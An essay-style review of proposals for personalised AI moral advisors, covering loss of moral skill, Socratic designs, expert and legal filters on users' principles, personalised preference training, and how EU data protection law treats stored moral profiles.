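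Volkman and Gabriels (2023) warn in *AI Moral Enhancement* that relying on a machine for moral advice could leave its errors uncorrected. Nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check the machine against, so people have to notice its mistakes, and relying on it may weaken the judgment they need to do so. The problem is worse for a personal advisor, because only the user can confirm that a rule describes her principles. An accountant who has stopped thinking about moral questions will also give worse answers when the program asks her to update her profile.

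These worries are plausible, but they rest on argument and analogy. Landes and colleagues cite research on people who navigate by GPS and lose some of their sense of direction. Neither they nor Volkman and Gabriels tested people's moral judgment before and after using an advisor. The GPS comparison may also be too pessimistic, because building a detailed profile is itself moral practice. The user judges dozens of cases, explains her verdicts and resolves conflicts between them, while a driver just enters an address and follows the arrows. The comparison fits a ready-made advisor better, since its user can choose a tradition and never think about a case.

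Volkman and Gabriels prefer a different design, but they partly defend such advisors against Klincewicz's objection, because better information and more consistency can help people whose standards are reasonable.

### Acting for the right reasons

O'Neill and colleagues worry more about people doing the right thing without knowing why than about lost skill. Suppose the best choice for Flora is to eat her grandmother's chicken. If she eats it only because the program recommended it, and doesn't recognise that accepting the meal shows appreciation, her action may have little moral worth. She will also be no better prepared for her next visit.

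Naming the criteria that determined the advice partly answers this objection. Flora can then eat the chicken because she wants to show her grandmother appreciation, and the program has only reminded her of that reason. O'Neill and colleagues accept that the problem largely disappears if the user acquires adequate reasons, but they doubt that complex AI systems can supply them. A weighted sum with three named criteria is easy to explain, but the scores that go into it are harder to explain, especially when a language model estimates how hurt the grandmother would be.

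O'Neill and colleagues also say that it may be permissible to defer to another person's moral advice in some cases, such as when the stakes are low or when the advice is about how to put shared values into practice. Advice based on the user's own criteria resembles the second case, since she has already accepted the values. But O'Neill and colleagues note that people can hold a human advisor responsible for bad advice, which they may not be able to do with software.

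Liu and colleagues raise a puzzle about whether such advice is needed. If the user can tell good moral advice from bad, she already knows what good advice looks like and hardly needs the advisor. But people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't find themselves. The accountant may see at once that going for two hours is better than either option she had considered. A user may also not know a relevant fact, like Flora, who thinks that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon.

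They also doubt whether the advice comes from the user in any meaningful sense. The profile is a noisy measurement of her values at one time, so by following it she may be obeying an outside expert rather than using her own judgment. This is a good reason to let her override the rules, but it is a weaker objection to advice in general, because a friend who reminds her of what she said last year also relies on an old and incomplete record.

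Liu and colleagues concede that using an advisor doesn't remove the user's responsibility. They cite the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest for advice, he already has some idea of what that priest will say, so he partly decides by choosing whom to ask. Similarly, a user makes a moral choice when she sets up a utilitarian advisor, and another when she follows its advice.

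### Asking instead of advising

Landes and colleagues favour a Socratic advisor, which questions users about their reasoning and leaves them to reach their own conclusion. It might ask the accountant why she thinks Maya would feel abandoned, whether she would expect Maya to come if their positions were reversed, and what another evening of preparation would add. It can also point out a factual mistake or a contradiction, but it would not tell her to go for two hours.

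Volkman and Gabriels think that a single questioner would still not provide the disagreement through which people improve their moral views. They propose several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, such as Stoicism, Buddhism or Aristotelian ethics. A Stoic mentor might ask which parts of Monday's presentation are under the accountant's control, while an Aristotelian one might ask what a good friend would do. Hearing both would make it harder for her to treat either as an authority.

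Questions can steer people as well. Landes and colleagues point out that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction, and the chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment persuaded people partly by asking questions. Landes and colleagues also allow an inspiration machine to make assertions if the user treats those assertions as something to think about. Whether a reply encourages deference therefore depends on how the user treats it as well as on whether it is a question.

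Landes and colleagues acknowledge that the Socratic approach also takes effort. A burned-out accountant may not want a long discussion about friendship on the night of the party. O'Neill and colleagues begin with Flora in a restaurant, unsure what to order while a waiter stands at the table. A quick answer about how the chickens were kept would help her then, and she could think about the moral status of animals later.

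Much of the dispute comes from different aims. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, so advice that only improves a decision doesn't count. Giubilini and Savulescu mainly want to help people act by their own standards. A recommendation may serve the accountant best if she wants to make a good decision tonight, but if she wants to get better at judging such situations, she probably needs more questions and fewer recommendations.

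One program can do both. It asks which way she leans and why, then raises the consideration from her profile that she seems to have overlooked. If she still wants a recommendation, it gives one and names the criteria that decided it. For a kind of decision she faces often, it could withhold its recommendation every other time and check whether her decision fits her own rules.

Researchers could test the claim about lost skill in a similar way. They would give one group of users recommendations for six months, a second group only questions, and a third group no advisor. Before and after, everyone would judge 20 new cases without help, and the researchers would count how many of each person's verdicts fit the rules that person endorses. If the group with recommendations fell from 15 to 12 on average while the others stayed at 15, that would be evidence of lost skill. If the group with questions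 rose to 17, the extra effort of answering them would have improved people's unaided judgment in a way that recommendations didn't.

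## Limits on the rules a system should accept

An advisor that helps an accountant stand by her friends would be just as useful to a landlord who believes that foreign tenants deserve worse treatment. Giubilini and Savulescu raise this objection to their own proposal, noting that the software would work equally well with the criteria of a saint or a psychopath. They concede that reflecting on its advice makes people more moral only if they already have some basic commitment to being moral, which many people lack.

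Acting consistently on one's own principles can make one's conduct worse. Suppose a landlord refuses repairs to foreign tenants on principle, but meets a family with a baby and no heating, feels sorry for them and has the boiler fixed. By his own standards this is a lapse, and an advisor that helps him live up to those standards would tell him not to fix the boiler. Testing his rules on held-out cases would not reveal the problem, because such tests show only whether the rules describe him accurately, which these do.

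### Filters set by experts

Giubilini and Savulescu reply that the advisor should accept the widest possible range of criteria within a few fixed limits, which they call moral filters. A pool of moral experts would help choose these filters, which might, for example, prevent the advisor from ever recommending killing or stealing. They justify the limits on practical grounds. Liberal societies enforce respect, tolerance and the protection of life even against people who reject these principles, because people with different moral views have to live together. A designer can likewise set limits without first proving that morality is objective.

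The advisor's proponents admit that killing can be right in defence of others, and that stealing can be right to save someone from starvation. The advisor would be unreliable in such cases, but they consider them very rare, and a user who knows about this limitation is no worse off than someone without an advisor. Later versions might recognise some exceptions, such as killing someone who is about to blow up a building.

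The gap may be larger than they suggest. A daughter whose father asks her to take him to an assisted-dying clinic, a couple considering an abortion and a conscript all face decisions that some people would say are about killing. If the filter blocks advice in all these cases, people get no help from the system with some of the hardest decisions. The experts could rule that abortion is not killing, but they would then be settling a moral question for the users.

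It is also unclear why moral experts should set the filters. Their expertise would matter most if the filters expressed moral truths, but Giubilini and Savulescu avoid saying that they do. If the filters are meant to let people live together, a parliament or a panel of citizens has at least as good a claim to set them.

The voting rule affects how much pluralism is left. Suppose ten experts review 100 principles and each objects to five. If a single objection blocks a principle, they could block as many as 50. If blocking takes nine objections, they can block at most five, because a sixth would bring the total needed to 54 objections and they have only 50. Requiring near-unanimity to block a principle suits a justification based on living together, but it lets through any principle that two of the ten experts would tolerate.

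Giubilini and Savulescu describe the filters both as limits on the criteria a user can enter and as limits on the advice the program can give. The two kinds of limit prevent different harms. John, the racist in Klincewicz's example, gave full weight to justice and benevolence, so his criteria would pass any filter. A manager's principle of looking after her family would also pass. It is a good reason to visit her mother, but when she is hiring, it favours her nephew over a better candidate. To prevent that, the program has to check who its advice would harm in each situation. Even this check would miss the harm to the other candidate if the manager didn't mention them.

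The program should also tell users when it has filtered out a principle. Suppose the landlord enters profit, reliability and the tenants' origin, and the filter removes origin without telling him. The program then tells him what to do "if these are your principles", although it has changed them. Removing origin may not improve the advice either. If foreign tenants are less likely to complain to the authorities, the program could still recommend neglecting their boiler on grounds of profit alone.

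### Hard and soft ethics

Donati and colleagues rely mainly on the law to set the limits. They use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics concerns the rights and duties that shape or challenge the law, and it can require people to break an existing law. Soft ethics concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law requires, without going against it. They want their profiles to hold only soft ethics, which they extend to cover any choice the law leaves open.

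The software's proponents accept that it will serve people with opposing values, and compare this to valuing a free press whatever it publishes. The software would have built-in limits that no user could change. The stricter the law, the less room a user would have for personal choices.

Donati and colleagues often treat hard ethics as little more than legal compliance, as in their example of a railway booking site that obeys data protection law. But Floridi's hard ethics can also justify breaking the law. If a town bans feeding homeless people in its parks, someone may feel morally bound to break the ban. Software confined to soft ethics, which stays within the law, could not advise them to do so.

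A legal limit also changes the pharmacist's case. With Savulescu and Maslen's weights, supplying the heart medicine scored highest if legality weighed less than 0.7. If the law is a fixed limit and forbids supplying it, her weight for legality has no effect, so the program has no reason to measure it for this decision.

The two kinds of limit give different results:

| What the user wants to do | Filter against killing and stealing | Limit set by law |
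|---|---|---|
| Supply heart medicine without a prescription | Allows it | Blocks it, unless the law permits emergency supplies |
| Feed homeless people where the town forbids it | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Steal bread for starving children | Blocks it | Usually blocks it |
| Cut off a son because he is gay | Allows it | Allows it |

Neither limit stops the parent in the last row, whose cruelty, like much everyday cruelty, is legal. A broader filter requiring respect for others might block the advice, but it might also turn away a religious parent who wants to know how to keep both her faith and her relationship with her son.

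### A piece of fruit

Donati and colleagues give a worked example that shows how difficult it can be to apply a legal limit. It produces a rule that the user takes a piece of fruit in a private park. If local law counts this as theft, the rule falls outside soft ethics, which they designed the model to represent. They reply that recording a preference is different from endorsing it or acting on it, and that even dubious preferences make a profile more realistic.

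If a user judges that it is acceptable to take fruit from a park where doing so is unlawful, the program could keep that verdict but not recommend taking the fruit. This is better than deleting the verdict, because the verdict may help with lawful cases, such as whether to take a sweet from a bowl on an empty reception desk. But the program then has to check the law for each new action, because a rule that gives lawful advice about the sweet gives unlawful advice about the fruit.

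The system also has to decide what to tell a user whose own standards allow her to take a plum when the law does not. A flat refusal would treat taking the plum as seriously as taking money from a shop's till. A more useful reply would explain the conflict and suggest asking the owner. An advisor can say this because the user makes the decision. Software that acts for her has to either take the fruit or leave it, so there is a stronger case for giving it a strict legal limit.

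### Personal or pooled preferences

Developers commonly train language models on preferences pooled from many people. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that this serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everyone. The problem grows with the number of preferences. If three preferences are independent and each has a 60 per cent majority, only about 22 per cent of people are in the majority on all three.

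Gârbacea also argues that no method of pooling preferences is neutral, because each favours some values over others. Pooled models may make opinions more uniform too. Gârbacea cites research in which prolonged use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70 per cent.

These are good reasons to adapt a model's style, but weaker reasons to adapt its moral advice. If one person gets a short explanation and another gets a long one, nobody else is affected. The gains of 15 to 30 per cent that Gârbacea reports come from a benchmark of personalised language tasks, so they don't show that personalising moral advice improves it.

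Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", with different rules for different parts of an answer. A model may freely adapt its style, tone and level of detail. On value-laden topics it needs safeguards, such as letting users see, correct and delete what it has learned about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to other people must stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea would set these limits through open deliberation that people can challenge. This would give the public a larger role than it has in Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, which uses a pool of experts.

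As a general principle, a model can adapt behaviour that mainly affects the user, but not behaviour that affects others. Applied strictly, this would rule out most personalised moral advice, since reporting a colleague or refusing a customer medicine always affects someone else. A looser version would let the pharmacist's profile set how much weight the law gets, but not how dangerous it is to miss three days of heart medicine. In Savulescu and Maslen's weighted sum, the weights would be her own, but the factual estimates behind the scores would be the same for everyone.

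Gârbacea also warns of "value lock-in", in which a system that satisfies people's current values too well may remove the friction that would have led them to reconsider, such as the landlord's doubts about the cold family. Gârbacea therefore wants personalised systems to show users other viewpoints and challenge their beliefs, which might help the landlord more than a filter that only blocks his request.

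### Other people's criteria

Giubilini and Savulescu suggest sharing the advisor with a partner or close friends, so that it can take their values into account in decisions that affect them. If a man's wife is vegetarian, the advisor could remind him when he books a restaurant.

A user's wife may want a vegetarian meal for herself, or she may believe that nobody should eat meat, including him. Suppose a steakhouse and a vegetarian café would both serve her a good dinner. He cares only about staff pay, on which the steakhouse scores 0.8 and the café 0.3. Her principle against eating meat scores −1 for the steakhouse and 1 for the café. If the program gives her principle a weight of *w*, the totals are 0.8 − *w* and 0.3 + *w*, so the café wins once *w* is above 0.25. If he sets the weight, it shows how much he wants to defer to her views, but if she sets it, she partly controls an advisor that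 is supposed to follow his principles. A sensible default would be to make sure she can eat well, and to count her views about his meal only if he agrees.

Sharing does not help people outside the group, such as the landlord's tenants, who will never enter their criteria into his advisor. The program could list everyone affected by each option and their possible objections, but those objections would still be guesses. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest linking the advisor to people with similar values so that it can learn from their choices. The landlord's advisor would then probably learn from other landlords who share his prejudice.

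A shared advisor can also reveal one user's secrets to another. Suppose a woman who has always kept a religious diet quietly removes it from her criteria. Her husband's restaurant suggestions change, and he may guess that she has lost her faith before she is ready to tell him.

### What a stored profile reveals

In the European Union, a company that stores moral profiles has to follow strict rules on sensitive data. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, controls how organisations use information about identifiable people. Its Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception for an advisor is the user's explicit consent to one or more specified purposes. A user's consent to the company using her beliefs to advise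 her does not allow it to use them for advertising.

A profile that never names a religion can still be sensitive, because someone's verdicts on contraception, Sunday work and assisted dying may together suggest what she believes. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including information about their partners. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes the court's reading of the GDPR as very broad, and Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* (2022) explains that the special protection also covers inferred information. Deleting the "religion" field is therefore not enough if the other answers still reveal it.

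The GDPR does not apply to a man who notes down his wife's beliefs for purely household purposes, but it does apply to a company that provides the means to process them. Article 9 requires consent from the person the data describe, so his consent does not cover her beliefs. The company could ask her directly, or store only that the couple needs a restaurant with vegetarian dishes, without recording why.

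These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. The proposal includes a new exception for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the governments added safeguards to this exception. A negotiating paper from the Council presidency suggested limiting it to "incidental and residual" processing. That limit would make the exception little help to a moral advisor, which stores beliefs on purpose.

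None of these changes was law in late November. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. Until new rules take effect, a company that relies on consent must still get explicit consent.

Replacing names with codes would not exempt the company either. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same coded data may be personal for the organisation that holds them but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. An advisor has to link each profile to its user, so the company that runs the advisor can identify that user.

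A recent case about church records, also summarised by Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, raises a problem for profiles that keep a history. A former Catholic in Belgium wanted the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its register of baptisms, but the diocese only crossed out his entry, leaving it legible. On 1 October 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice, gave a non-binding opinion that the GDPR covers such registers and that he may seek erasure. She added that the national court must consider whether the Church has compelling reasons to keep his details.

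Keeping replaced rules and their dates in a moral profile helps the program distinguish a real change of mind from a passing mood. But a user who has left her church may not want a record of what she used to believe. The program should let her delete both the old rules and the verdicts they were based on, since it could otherwise derive the same rules again.
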